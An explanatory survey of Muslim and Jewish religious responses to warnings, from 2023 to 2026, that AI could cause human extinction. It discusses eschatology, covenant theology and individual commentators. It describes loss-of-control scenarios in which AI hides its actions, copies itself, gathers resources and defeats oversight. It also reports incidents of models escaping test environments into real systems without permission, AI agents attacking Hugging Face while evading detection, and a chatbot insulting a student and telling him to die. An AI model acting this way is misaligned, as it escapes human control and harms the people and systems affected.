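# Muslim and Jewish religious commentary on AI extinction warnings since 2023

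## The extinction warnings and what Islam and Judaism teach about the end of the world

Since 2023, many of the scientists and executives who build artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly warned that it could kill every human being. Imams, rabbis, Islamic institutes and Jewish educators have responded. Some of their responses concern technology or politics and are not specifically religious. Others depend on eschatology, the much older religious teaching about how the world ends, who ends it, what has to happen first and what follows. Islam and Judaism both have detailed eschatologies, but neither mentions thinking machines.

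### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement). According to the statement, the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger that AI will wipe out humanity, as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates and two prominent scientists in Beijing, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng, also signed. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signers in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

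The sentence deliberately gives no date, mechanism or policy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble is more than twice as long as the statement and explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. A short text let them do so without first agreeing on anything else. It also gave a rabbi or imam who replied in 2023 very little to respond to beyond a claim that the danger exists and a list of famous names.

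The next public call came on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a US campaigning organisation, demanded "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that the work could proceed safely and under human control, and until the public clearly supported it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, listed Hinton and Bengio again, along with Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former security adviser Susan Rice and several religious leaders.

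Signing this second text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, did not commit anyone to a belief in extinction. Its preamble lists the loss of people's economic usefulness, freedoms and dignity before ending with "potential human extinction", so a cleric could sign out of concern for dignity alone. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed both texts, put extinction first. In Hardin, he describes the proposal as only a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of wiping people out.

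The Center for AI Safety, in its newsletter, described the 2023 statement as an attempt to establish agreement about the risk and the 2025 statement as adding a call to action. It also reported the main objection, made by Dean Ball, that the 2025 statement did not explain how a moratorium would work and that enforcing one would be hard. The writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can come first and motivate people to work out the details.

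Later warnings included dates and percentages. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030 or soon after. Within hours, two colleagues who were staying at the company backed him. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (the work of making AI systems want what their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than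 100 million people overnight.

Six days later Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July, wrote that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent it might be running out. He thought a safe outcome was still possible if the companies stopped racing one another. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) reported that Amodei had by then called for a slowdown in advanced AI development, with support from Altman and Elon Musk. President Donald Trump called the industry's plea for regulation a "hoax".

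Other critics shared Trump's suspicion, telling Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to attract rules that would shut out smaller rivals. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so they did have a financial motive. That motive is a poor explanation for Coxon's warning, since he had just given up his job, and it does not explain why university scientists with no shares to sell signed in 2023. But Coxon may be sincere and still be wrong, and a religious listener with no technical training has to decide how far to trust him.

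### How loss of control could lead to extinction

Most of these people fear a loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Developers train a system towards a goal, but it learns a slightly different one. While the system is weak, they notice the mistake and fix it. But almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off. A system much more capable than its makers could therefore hide what it is doing, copy itself elsewhere and gather resources, even without hating anyone. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) retells the best-known illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth, including people. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an engineering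 study of how control systems fail, describes highly capable AI taking over critical systems and diverting resources that people need to live.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey published in February 2026, names three conditions that would all have to hold for people to lose control of an AI system: the system must be able to defeat human oversight, it must tend to use its abilities that way, and people must have given it enough access to do harm. Experts disagree about all three. Some regard extinction as plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report found that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but fell well short of what loss of control would require. In the summer of 2026, as Huamani recounts, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their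 models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Those incidents bear on the first condition, but breaking into a computer system is far short of causing human extinction.

Thelot, whose essay appeared with the Social Science Research Council, doubts the extinction story for a different reason. It follows the plot of older prophecies of the end: a corrupt world, a warning, a time of trial, a decisive moment, a rescue and then paradise. Thelot concludes that the warnings deserve more attention as an expression of ancient fears than as a guide to policy. The resemblance is real, but it cannot settle whether the machines are dangerous, since people who knew nothing of bacteria also told stories about plagues that were killing them.

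The comparison also leaves out a difference that matters a great deal to believers. In the AI warnings, extinction is the last thing that happens, with nobody left to remember it, whereas Islam and traditional Judaism teach that the dead will rise and God will judge them.

### The Hour and its signs in Islam

Muslims call the moment when God ends the present world the Hour. In Qur'an 7:187, people ask Muhammad when it will come, and God tells him to answer that only God knows and that it will arrive without warning. Verse 39:68 describes a blast on a horn at which everyone in the heavens and on earth falls dead, except those whom God spares, and a second blast at which the dead stand up again. The death of all humanity is therefore part of the Islamic creed, but God brings it about and sets the date.

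Although the date is secret, Islamic tradition describes events that will come before it, called the signs of the Hour. Scholars divide them into minor and major signs. The minor signs are changes in society, such as knowledge disappearing, killing spreading, and barefoot shepherds competing to put up tall buildings. Muslims have long seen many of the minor signs around them. The major signs are much stranger and come close to the end.

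The standard list of major signs is in Sahih Muslim, a ninth-century collection of hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) that Sunni Muslims rank among the two most reliable. Muhammad finds some companions discussing the Hour and tells them that it will not come until they have seen ten signs:

- smoke
- the Dajjal
- a beast
- the sun rising from the west
- the descent of Jesus, son of Mary
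- Gog and Magog
- a collapse of the earth in the east
- another in the west
- a third in Arabia
- a fire from Yemen that drives people to the place where they will gather

Other reports put the signs in a different order, and scholars have argued about the sequence for centuries.

The Dajjal is the great deceiver, blind in one eye, who claims to be God and misleads people with false wonders, such as making rain fall on command. Some Muslim speakers have compared AI with him. Jesus, whom Muslims regard as a prophet that God raised up alive, then returns and kills the Dajjal near the town of Lod, in present-day Israel. Gog and Magog, destructive peoples whom a righteous king had shut behind a barrier, according to chapter 18 of the Qur'an, then pour out over the earth until God destroys them. A time of plenty follows. Finally, a gentle wind takes the souls of the believers, and the Hour, the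 end of the world, comes upon the worst of those who are left.

The Mahdi, who is not among the ten, is a guided leader descended from Muhammad whom many Muslims expect to fill the earth with justice before the end of the world. Sunni belief in him depends on hadith outside the two most trusted collections, and a few scholars, including the historian Ibn Khaldun, have doubted those reports. He is much more central to the faith of Twelver Shia Muslims, who are the majority in Iran and Iraq. They identify him with their twelfth Imam, born in the ninth century, who they believe is alive but hidden until God sends him back.

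### The messianic age, the six thousand years and the covenant with Noah

Jewish teaching is less fixed. Its main hope is the messianic age, the expected time of redemption and peace under the Messiah. Thelot illustrates it with the two passages from Isaiah that Jews and Christians quote most, in which nations turn their swords into ploughshares (2:4) and the wolf lives with the lamb (11:6–9). In the book of Ezekiel, a war with Gog, from the land of Magog, comes before that peace. The same names appear in the Qur'an, but in a different story.

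Jewish schools of thought all expect people to be alive in the messianic age, but they disagree about how much it will differ from ordinary history. Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and legal authority, taught that nature will carry on as before and that the great change will be political, with Israel free of foreign rule. He read Isaiah's wolf and lamb as a metaphor for peace between peoples. Others expected open miracles. Reform Judaism has given up the idea of a single Messiah and mostly speaks of an age that people help to bring about.

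In the Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic law and debate, Rav Katina teaches that the world will last six thousand years and then lie desolate for a thousand (Sanhedrin 97a). A second tradition on the same page divides the six thousand years into three periods: two thousand years of chaos, two thousand of Torah (God's teaching to Israel) and two thousand that belong to the Messiah. By the traditional Jewish count, the year 5787 began in September 2026, so the year 6000 falls in 2239 and 2240. Someone who took this literally would expect the world to last more than two centuries longer and would think Coxon's deadline far too early. Few rabbis use the passage with such confidence. Maimonides treated Rav Katina's saying as one man's opinion, and the next page of the Talmud records a curse on those who calculate the end.

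The covenant with Noah is God's promise in Genesis, after the flood, not to destroy all life again. It appears in two forms, one broader than the other. In Genesis 8:21 God resolves never again to strike down every living thing "as I have done", while in 9:11 God promises Noah that the waters of a flood will never again cut off all flesh. Read narrowly, the promise to Noah rules out only another flood of water. The Talmud considers this reading in Zevachim 116a, where frightened kings ask the prophet Balaam whether God might send a flood of fire instead, and Balaam answers that God has sworn not to destroy all flesh. Even on Balaam's broader reading, the oath covers only God's own actions, and the verses leave open whether God must also stop people from destroying themselves.

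### Three questions about extinction under God

A believer who hears that AI could kill everyone can therefore object on several grounds. Each is a separate claim that needs its own defence, though people often combine them in a phrase such as "God would not allow it".

The question of power is whether a created machine could end humanity if God governs the world. Even strict belief in God's control does not necessarily rule this out. Many Sunni theologians have held that God directly causes every event, so that fire has no power of its own to burn cotton. On that view a machine has no power of its own to kill, but neither does a virus, and viruses kill people by God's leave. The doctrine is about who is finally responsible for an event, and believers cannot use it to predict which events will happen.

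Jews look mainly to the covenant with Noah to answer whether God has promised that humanity will not be destroyed. The Qur'an also tells the story of the flood, but without a matching promise to all living things. Sahih Muslim contains a narrower promise, in which God grants Muhammad that neither general famine nor an outside enemy will wipe out his community, though its members may still destroy one another. This promise applies to Muslims as a community and does not directly cover the rest of humanity.

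The question of sequence is whether foretold events that need living people must happen before humanity can end. If Jesus has yet to return and lead the believers, or the Messiah has yet to gather the Jewish people, then believers or Jews must still be alive when these events happen.

Suppose a Muslim engineer named Salma reads Coxon's posts. She thinks a machine could kill everyone, just as a plague could, because God often lets people suffer from what they have made, so she answers yes to the question of power. She answers no to the question of promise, because she knows of no promise that humanity will last forever and expects everyone to die at the Hour. She answers yes to the question of sequence, because she believes Jesus must return and the sun must rise in the west before the end. Neither has happened yet, and she concludes that AI will not wipe out humanity before then.

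The prophecies Salma relies on require some people to be alive, but they don't specify how many. A disaster that killed nine people in ten would leave every foretold event still possible. Her belief that these events must come first implies that the species will survive until then, but not that any particular person will. She can therefore hold it with complete confidence and still want governments to stop the AI race. The same is true of a Jew who relies on the covenant with Noah.

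### Who counts as a commentator, and what the record leaves out

The most important commentators are those with a recognised religious role: imams and Islamic scholars, rabbis, Islamic institutes and legal councils, and professional teachers of Judaism. Lay writers, such as a Muslim programmer with a blog or a Jewish newspaper columnist, sometimes think harder about extinction than the clergy do, but they have a different kind of authority and need separate treatment. Sunni Islam and Judaism have no equivalent of the pope, and authority varies even among clergy. A council's declaration has more weight than a sermon because it represents the agreement of its members, while a sermon usually represents only the preacher's view.

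Most of what clergy say never reaches print. Imams preach every Friday and rabbis every Sabbath, sometimes to only a few dozen people. Orthodox Jewish law forbids using recording equipment on the Sabbath, so Orthodox synagogues do not record the week's main sermon. In Egypt and Turkey, state religious authorities set the text or subject of the Friday sermon, and what they publish may reflect the government's priorities more than the preacher's.

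The record also favours American and British speakers, especially those who already write for newspapers or run podcasts, because English sources are the easiest to find. Discussion in Arabic, Urdu, Persian, Turkish or Indonesian is much harder for outsiders to trace. Much of the teaching in Haredi (strictly Orthodox Jewish) communities, including Hasidic groups, is also hard to trace, because many of their rabbis teach in Yiddish or Hebrew and discourage internet use.

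For these reasons, nobody can work out from published remarks what share of Muslims or Jews, or even of their clergy, takes the warnings seriously. Silence about extinction is particularly easy to misread. A rabbi who writes about students cheating with chatbots, or a council that rules on whether AI may issue religious opinions, may think extinction is impossible or likely, or may never have been asked about it.

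## Whether religious commentators believed the warnings

Religious commentators mostly judged warnings that AI could kill everyone as anyone else would, by asking how capable the machines were, who was giving the warning and what that person stood to gain. In an April 2023 essay for the Jewish news agency JTA, a New York rabbi left the matter open, writing that the technology was going to destroy the world or solve all of its problems, "depending on whom you believe". Most of those who later took a position in the religious press were lay people, several of them engineers.

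Religious news sites also reported the warnings, which doesn't mean they endorsed them. In September 2026, The Yeshiva World's *DIRE WARNING* told Orthodox readers about the resignation of Jacob Coxon, whom it called Jacob Cookson. A month later, the Jewish World Review carried *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a column in which Michael Hiltzik blamed "full-blown panic" on a couple of current and former Anthropic employees. Neither article is evidence of what any rabbi thinks.

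### Taking the danger seriously

Paul Socken, a retired professor who founded the Jewish Studies programme at the University of Waterloo, accepted the warning outright. His essay *Putting the Human Back Into Humanity*, apparently from 2023, appeared in the Jewish Journal. It begins with a warning from Nick Bostrom, director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that machines far more intelligent than people could "shape the future according to their preference". Socken writes that such experts "are not speaking about science fiction".

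His other evidence is weaker. Socken reports, by way of the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, that AI experts in a 2022 survey agreed that people had virtually no chance of controlling future advanced AI. The survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, found no such agreement. Researchers gave a median 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10% when the question named human inability to control AI as the cause. Socken seems to have mistaken the wording of that question for its answer. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how a later survey by the same group framed the question. Even a 5% chance would justify Socken's concern, but it is far from the near-certainty he reported.

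Socken accepts the danger but says little about how to avert it. He asks whether people are making "a new pagan god" out of circuits and wires, and he recommends the Jewish idea of covenant, in which each person is morally responsible for others, along with more humanities teaching for engineers. In another essay, *The Real Danger of AI* in Jewish Journal, he plays down the idea of a machine taking over the world "as in a horror movie" and worries more that AI will empty human life of its depth. He quotes a newspaper reader who wrote that "competence is what we should dread, not malevolence or evil". This is close to what AI scientists fear about a machine like Bostrom's paperclip maker, but Socken takes it as a remark about machine-made work passing for the real thing.

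The Forward's *How do we prevent the worst-case AI scenario?*, a 2023 essay in an American Jewish newspaper, is harder to classify as believing or doubting the warnings. The writer, a student of natural-resource management with a Jewish education, compares two well-known views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, expects human-like AI to kill everyone unless governments regulate it severely. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks Yudkowsky is far too certain. The writer concludes that "Cowen is probably right", yet still treats systems that "could wipe out humanity" as something engineers might build.

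Cowen argues in The Free Press' *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody foresaw the final effects of fire or the printing press and nobody can foresee those of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that when people have no idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon. Also, if AI could end humanity in twenty different ways, each with a 1% chance, and no two could happen together, each would be unlikely but the total chance would be 20%. Cowen gives a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's certainty but no reason to think the danger small, and the Forward's writer sensibly does not treat it as small.

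The essay proposes religious AI scientists as the remedy. It draws on *The Lonely Man of Faith* by Rabbi Joseph B. Soloveitchik, who found two human types in the opening chapters of Genesis: Adam I, who masters the world by making things, and Adam II, who tends the garden and asks why it exists. The writer argues that engineers with more of Adam II in them would know they had no right to build something that could end humanity. This might restrain a researcher tempted to gamble. It would do much less to prevent the honest mistakes in training that can lead to loss of control, since a devout engineer can make those as easily as an atheist.

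### A computer scientist's doubts, three years on

In August 2023, Mitch Marcus wrote in *The Power and Danger of Artificial Intelligence* that he "strongly doubt[ed]" AI was likely to threaten human existence. Marcus is a computer scientist and linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, not a rabbi. His essay appeared on Evolve, a website of Reconstructing Judaism, the central organisation of the liberal Reconstructionist movement. In *Chat GPT, Artificial Intelligence and Jewish Ethical Wisdom*, an interview for Evolve's podcast, he remembered studying AI by day and Jewish texts in the evening and feeling that "it was all part of the same thing".

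Marcus had set out much of his technical case two months earlier, in Evolve's *ChatGPT Is the Opposite of the Golem*. The golem, a clay man of Jewish legend, could think but not speak, and Marcus held that ChatGPT speaks without thinking. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, estimates how probable each possible next word is. Marcus explains that a crude one can do this by counting phrases in a large collection of writing. To estimate how likely "time" is to follow "upon a", it divides the number of times "upon a time" occurs by the number of times "upon a" occurs. After doing this for every pair of words, it can write by repeatedly adding a probable next word. A vocabulary of only 5,000 words gives 25 million pairs and 125 billion three-word sequences, so real models use neural networks instead of counts, and they look back over thousands of words.

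Marcus thought the principle remained the same, and concluded that ChatGPT "can't think and can't reason". He thought it was unlikely to work out how many of Alice's two apples were left after Bob stole one and Cheryl ate another, unless it had seen many similar problems.

That claim about ability has not held up. Models in late 2026 still produce text piece by piece, but they prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Marcus was wrong to infer "it cannot reason" from "it predicts the next word", because a program can hardly predict the next line of a correct new proof without doing something that works like reasoning. Developers have also added a training stage in which models attempt problems with checkable answers and learn from their successes. Philosophers can still dispute whether this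 is thinking, but the extinction warnings depend only on what the systems can do. Rabbi Max Hollander (2026) takes loss of control seriously in *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence*. He recalls that in July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own) planned and carried out an attack on the software company Hugging Face and tried to avoid detection.

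In his August essay, Marcus also responded to predictions that a single computer would outthink all of humanity by 2045, which assumed that computers would keep doubling in speed every two years. He argued that individual computers stopped getting faster in about 2005, when transistors became so small that quantum effects interfered. He was right about individual processors, but AI companies run many thousands of chips together, and the computing power behind their models has kept growing quickly.

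He also pointed out that much of the human brain is organised at birth, including a small area that recognises only faces, so nobody should expect a machine to organise itself just by taking in data. This may help explain why language models need far more text than any child hears. But it doesn't limit what they can eventually do, and a machine doesn't have to resemble a brain to be dangerous.

Finally, Marcus suspected the companies' motives. He thought it was no coincidence that the firms most dependent on the new models were warning of existential danger just as the popular press began reporting the models' weaknesses. In 2023 a company with an unreliable chatbot could indeed benefit if people called it terrifyingly powerful. By 2026 companies no longer needed that kind of help, and the warnings had grown louder. Danger is still part of the marketing. Frank Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic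 Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, described a commercial about asking "hard questions". But *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, by Parmy Olson (2026), reports that Amodei, the Anthropic chief who called for a slowdown, also admits that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. It would be odd for a company to admit this if it were trying to hide its product's weaknesses.

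Uzi Haddad, who heads the AI programme at the Jerusalem College of Technology, revived both doubts after Coxon resigned. In an interview with Yoni Kempinski (2026), *Israeli AI expert shatters scariest doomsday scenarios*, he said that a language model basically predicts the next word and that science fiction feeds the public's fear. He is more specific than Marcus about the motive, saying that companies that sell closed models are under pressure from cheaper open-source ones (a large Israeli firm, he says, cut its costs by about 90% by switching). He also shares the critics' worry that regulation could protect the giants, which is a good reason to look closely at any proposed regulation. His technical argument is less reassuring, because he attributes the newest abilities to the tools that developers connect to a model, and people would have to keep control of those tools as well as the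 model.

Rabbi Mois Navon, a former chip designer at the driving-technology company Mobileye who now heads a centre for AI ethics and Jewish philosophy at Bar-Ilan University, is one of the doubters. The introduction to his Hebrew interview with ynet, *אנשים יוצרים קשר רגשי עם הבינה המלאכותית, אבל ה–AI לא חי* (2026), describes him as rejecting the horror scenarios about AI agents despite the dangers. Navon argues that AI works by statistics and has no subjective experience. He was disagreeing with researchers at Anthropic, who had invited him and other religious thinkers to San Francisco in April 2026 and who, he says, believe their model is conscious. His argument counts against giving the model rights but has little bearing on extinction, since a machine that feels nothing can still pursue a harmful goal.

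Marcus did not believe the warnings, but he was still concerned about AI. As a student in 1975, he went to hear about the moratorium that genetic researchers had just agreed to place on their own experiments, and found that a third of the audience came from the AI laboratory. In the 1980s he refused to help with a missile-defence system that might launch a counterattack without a human decision. In his 2023 essay he called for mandatory evaluation of new AI systems. He expected self-regulation to fail because AI was already a business, whereas the biologists had stopped before there was money in their field.

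### Between alarm and dismissal

In *Navigating the AI Revolution*, the Muslim media organisation OnePath Network asks "Should we be scared?" and whether this is "a sign of an approaching doomsday". It put its questions to Waleed Kadous, a Muslim computer scientist who has worked at Google and Uber. The Muslim website IslamiCity also carried an article based on the interview. Kadous talks about personalised misinformation, unemployment and chatbots that wrongly tell Muslims to wash their knees before prayer. The article concludes that AI is neither "an enemy to be feared" nor a magical solution, but does not return to the question of doomsday.

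Kadous, like Marcus, calls language models "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that put words together by probability without understanding them. But he was answering a question about whether AI rivals God's power to create, and was not asked there whether such programs could kill people. He says AI does not rival that power, since people still cannot make even a fly, an example from Qur'an 22:73. He argues against fear on practical grounds, saying that Muslim scholars opposed the printing press and later satellite television, and that by the time they accepted these technologies they had missed the chance to shape them.

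He expects AI to amplify both the good and the evil already in society. Ephraim Horowitz takes a similar view in *Un-Artificial Thoughts about Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Orthodox Jewish magazine Where What When in October 2026. He writes that everything God created can serve good or evil, and that human free will decides which. He compares AI to nuclear technology, which provides clean energy but also killed more than 120,000 people within seconds in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The comparison works well for misuse but poorly for loss of control, because a bomb stays where its owners put it, and the AI scientists fear that an advanced system would not.

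Lawal Ibraheem Olaniyi, a mechanical engineering graduate from Nigeria, is closer to alarm. He opens *Should We Fear AI Development?*, published in early 2025 in the Ahmadiyya movement's magazine Al Hakam, by asking, "Is this the beginning of the end?" Ahmadis call themselves Muslims, but many Muslim bodies reject this, mainly because Ahmadis regard their founder, Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, as a prophet and the promised Messiah. They believe he fulfilled the prophecy of Jesus's return, so they cannot argue, as Salma did, that humanity must survive until Jesus comes back.

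Olaniyi relies on two of the best-known scientists who have warned about AI. Geoffrey Hinton asks people to imagine 10,000 copies of one AI system, each studying different data and sharing what it learns with the rest, as if 10,000 students took different degrees and each learned what all the others had. Yoshua Bengio says that the catastrophic scenarios all involve agents. OpenAI released its first agent, which could book tickets and order groceries, only a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face.

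Olaniyi argues that the Qur'an's command to "cast not yourselves into ruin with your own hands" applies to AI as it did to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. He wants developers to document their models, governments to monitor companies and international law to ban AI in warfare. These measures would work better against biased software and weapons than against a system that escapes its makers' control. He calls the fears valid but does not say whether the end has begun.

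### An unlikely event and an impossible one

Someone who doubts the forecast is judging machines and the people who build them, while someone who says "God would not allow it" is making a claim about God that would hold however powerful the machines became. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether the speaker's reason would also rule out extinction by an asteroid. Marcus's remarks about transistors would not, but a divine promise that humanity will survive would cover asteroids, nuclear war and AI.

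A model that solves word problems gives Marcus a reason to reconsider, but it gives no such reason to someone relying on a divine promise. *The Future and the Artificial*, a Future of Life Institute essay on Islamic teaching, describes revelation as a source of knowledge about human destiny from beyond the material world. Laboratory results cannot confirm or refute such knowledge.

Someone who finds extinction unlikely should still admit that it could happen, whereas someone sure that God had ruled it out would have to put the chance at zero. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Josh Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 experts and forecasters who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

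Marcus and Haddad think extinction by AI is unlikely, and neither gives God as a reason. The same is true of Navon's arguments as ynet reports them. The Forward's writer is agnostic about the forecast and hopes that faith will make scientists more careful, which is different from expecting God to step in. OnePath and Kadous don't discuss whether God would permit extinction.

Socken and Olaniyi both accept that the danger is serious and allow that people could bring disaster on themselves. The verse Olaniyi quotes would be pointless if they could not, though it does not mention humanity as a whole. Socken goes further in *Our Moral Ecology Is in Peril*, a Jewish Journal essay on climate change and war. He writes that God promised after the flood never to destroy the world again, and has since left it to the human race "to sustain or destroy our world".

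Thelot, in an outline of end-time stories for the Social Science Research Council, writes that religious versions often end with God stepping in, while technological ones may depend on a scientific breakthrough or new rules. By that measure, these believers mostly tell the technological version, because they place their hopes in evaluations, laws and better engineers. Rabbi Pinchas Goldschmidt, president of the Conference of European Rabbis, comes closer to the religious version in *The creeping dangers of AI*, where he repeats the Hasidic masters' advice to trust that the world is developing for the good. A believer could follow that advice and still expect the machines to become as powerful as Coxon fears.

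## Jewish responses that turned from extinction to human worth and Torah study

In published synagogue sermons, rabbis most often respond to the extinction warnings by mentioning them, or the fear behind them, and then spending the rest of the sermon on something machines cannot replace, such as conscience or friendship. They agree that AI is alarming, and some ask for safeguards. Haredi leaders have been much more hostile to AI, but they have mostly talked about the danger to Torah study and to the souls of the young rather than extinction.

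### An essay from the week of the extinction statement

St John's Wood Synagogue in London published one of the earliest examples, Shul in the Wood's *AI on the Altar*, in the week the extinction statement came out. The writer quotes the statement, calls it alarming and says that existing discussions of AI ethics at Oxford, Harvard and elsewhere "need to be escalated". The writer also says that AI may help to find new drugs but needs controls, and compares it to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. The story illustrates loss of control well, because the apprentice can start the enchanted broom but can't stop it. The writer does not say what the controls should be, and moves on to the "one area of our lives" that, in the writer's view, AI will not affect.

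That area is spiritual growth. The week's Torah reading described the gifts that the princes of the tribes brought for the altar in the desert. The writer connects it with Exodus 20:22, which forbids building an altar from cut stones because a tool would profane them. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, explains the law with a midrash (a rabbinic interpretation) in which the altar exists to lengthen people's lives, so nobody should raise against it something that shortens them. On the usual reading, the tool counts as shortening life because it is metal, like the swords that kill people, and the altar lengthens life by letting people atone.

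The writer prefers a reading by Rabbi Michel Twerski, a Hasidic leader in Milwaukee. Twerski takes the tool that the Torah keeps away from the altar to mean technology in general, which "shortens" life in the sense that long jobs now take very little time. The writer concludes that nobody can save time on the way to God, that "there is no technology of the spirit", and that the spiritual world "remains intact and will always have value".

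This is persuasive as a point about prayer or repentance, since someone who gets a chatbot to write an apology has not really apologised. But Twerski's reading takes the verse further from the extinction statement than the usual reading, which is about tools that kill people. The scientists were worried about such tools too, and a preacher could have used the usual reading to ask what limits a useful but deadly tool needs. Extinction would also affect the spiritual world, which can stay intact only while somebody is alive to pray.

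### What the New Year sermons put in place of extinction

Rosh Hashanah, the Jewish New Year, celebrates the creation of the world and begins ten days of repentance that end on Yom Kippur. Synagogues are fullest then, and in September 2023 several American rabbis used the occasion to speak about AI. In *Rabbi Mosbacher’s Sermon on 1st Day of Rosh Hashanah 5784*, Mosbacher (2023) told the legend of the golem, while other rabbis looked for what machines lack.

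Rabbi Ben Herman of Mosaic Law Congregation in California began *Resilience and Courage* (2023) with several paragraphs that ChatGPT had written, and then admitted it. He told his congregation about the extinction statement and a March letter in which 1,000 people had asked for a six-month pause, and said that developers were "continuing full speed ahead". He wanted safeguards to grow with the risk, and recalled the passengers who had died that June in the submersible Titan. The comparison is a good one because the head of the company that built the Titan had dismissed engineers' warnings and was on board when it imploded.

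Herman then turned to resilience, saying that Jews had coped with the printing press and had created rabbinic Judaism after the Romans destroyed the Second Temple. He retold a Talmudic story in which God transports Moses many centuries into the future, to Rabbi Akiva's classroom. Moses cannot follow the lesson and is discouraged until Akiva tells a student that one of the laws comes from Moses. Herman used the story to argue that people's work can last through changes they don't understand. But Moses takes comfort from seeing that there are still students to learn. Herman's examples are all crises that some Jews survived, so they offer little help with extinction.

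Rabbi Dan Ross opened his sermon at Central Synagogue in Manhattan, *This Rosh HaShanah Sermon Was Not Written By ChatGPT* (Ross, 2023), with a mock-biblical verse that ChatGPT had composed for a colleague, in which the machines "overthrew their makers". He called it "pretty dark stuff" and asked the program for something less ominous. He came no closer than this to discussing extinction and did not mention the scientists' statement, asking instead whether people would still matter.

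Genesis says that God created people in the divine image, which is usually explained as reason, creativity or empathy. Ross pointed out that computers already win at chess, ChatGPT can write scripture of a sort, and people already use chatbots for company. Drawing on Genesis 3:5 and Maimonides, Ross argued that people differ from computers because they know good and bad, and so are responsible for what they do and able to repent. For example, when a lawyer filed a ChatGPT brief full of invented cases, the lawyer had to apologise to the court.

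This argument is stronger than one based on skill, because a more skilful machine would not refute it, but a very capable machine with no conscience is close to what the AI scientists fear. Ross quoted the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn as saying that AI systems "have one goal—winning", but he used this to show how people differ from them. His example of good stewardship was Microsoft, which shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users taught it to post racist abuse, and then apologised. Microsoft could shut Tay down because Tay had no way to resist. A company that had lost control of its system could not do the same, and an apology would be impossible if the system had killed everyone.

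Two years later, Rabbi Dan Dorsch of Congregation Etz Chaim did not mention extinction in *What Does it Mean to Be Human in the Era of AI?* (2025), although he expected AI to surpass human cognition by 2030. He was disturbed by a message that Google's Gemini had sent to a student in Michigan, telling him that he was "not special" and was "a stain on the universe". Dorsch left out that the message also told the student to die. He worried that people might believe the insult. He quoted the Hasidic master Shlomo of Karlin, who taught that the worst thing the evil urge can do is make people forget that they are children of a king.

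Dorsch named three things that belong to people: being truly present for one another, wisdom, and the task of finishing the world God left incomplete. He also said people are the conductors of this train, not its passengers. He meant this as encouragement, but the extinction debate is about whether people will stay in charge, and he gave no reason to think they will.

Ross and Dorsch both used a debate from the Talmud (Eruvin 13b) about whether it would have been better if God had never created humanity. As Ross told it, the rabbis voted that it would have been better, and added that since people exist, they should examine their deeds. Neither preacher connected this debate with extinction. The vote would not make extinction acceptable, since a person can wish never to have been born and still have a right not to be killed.

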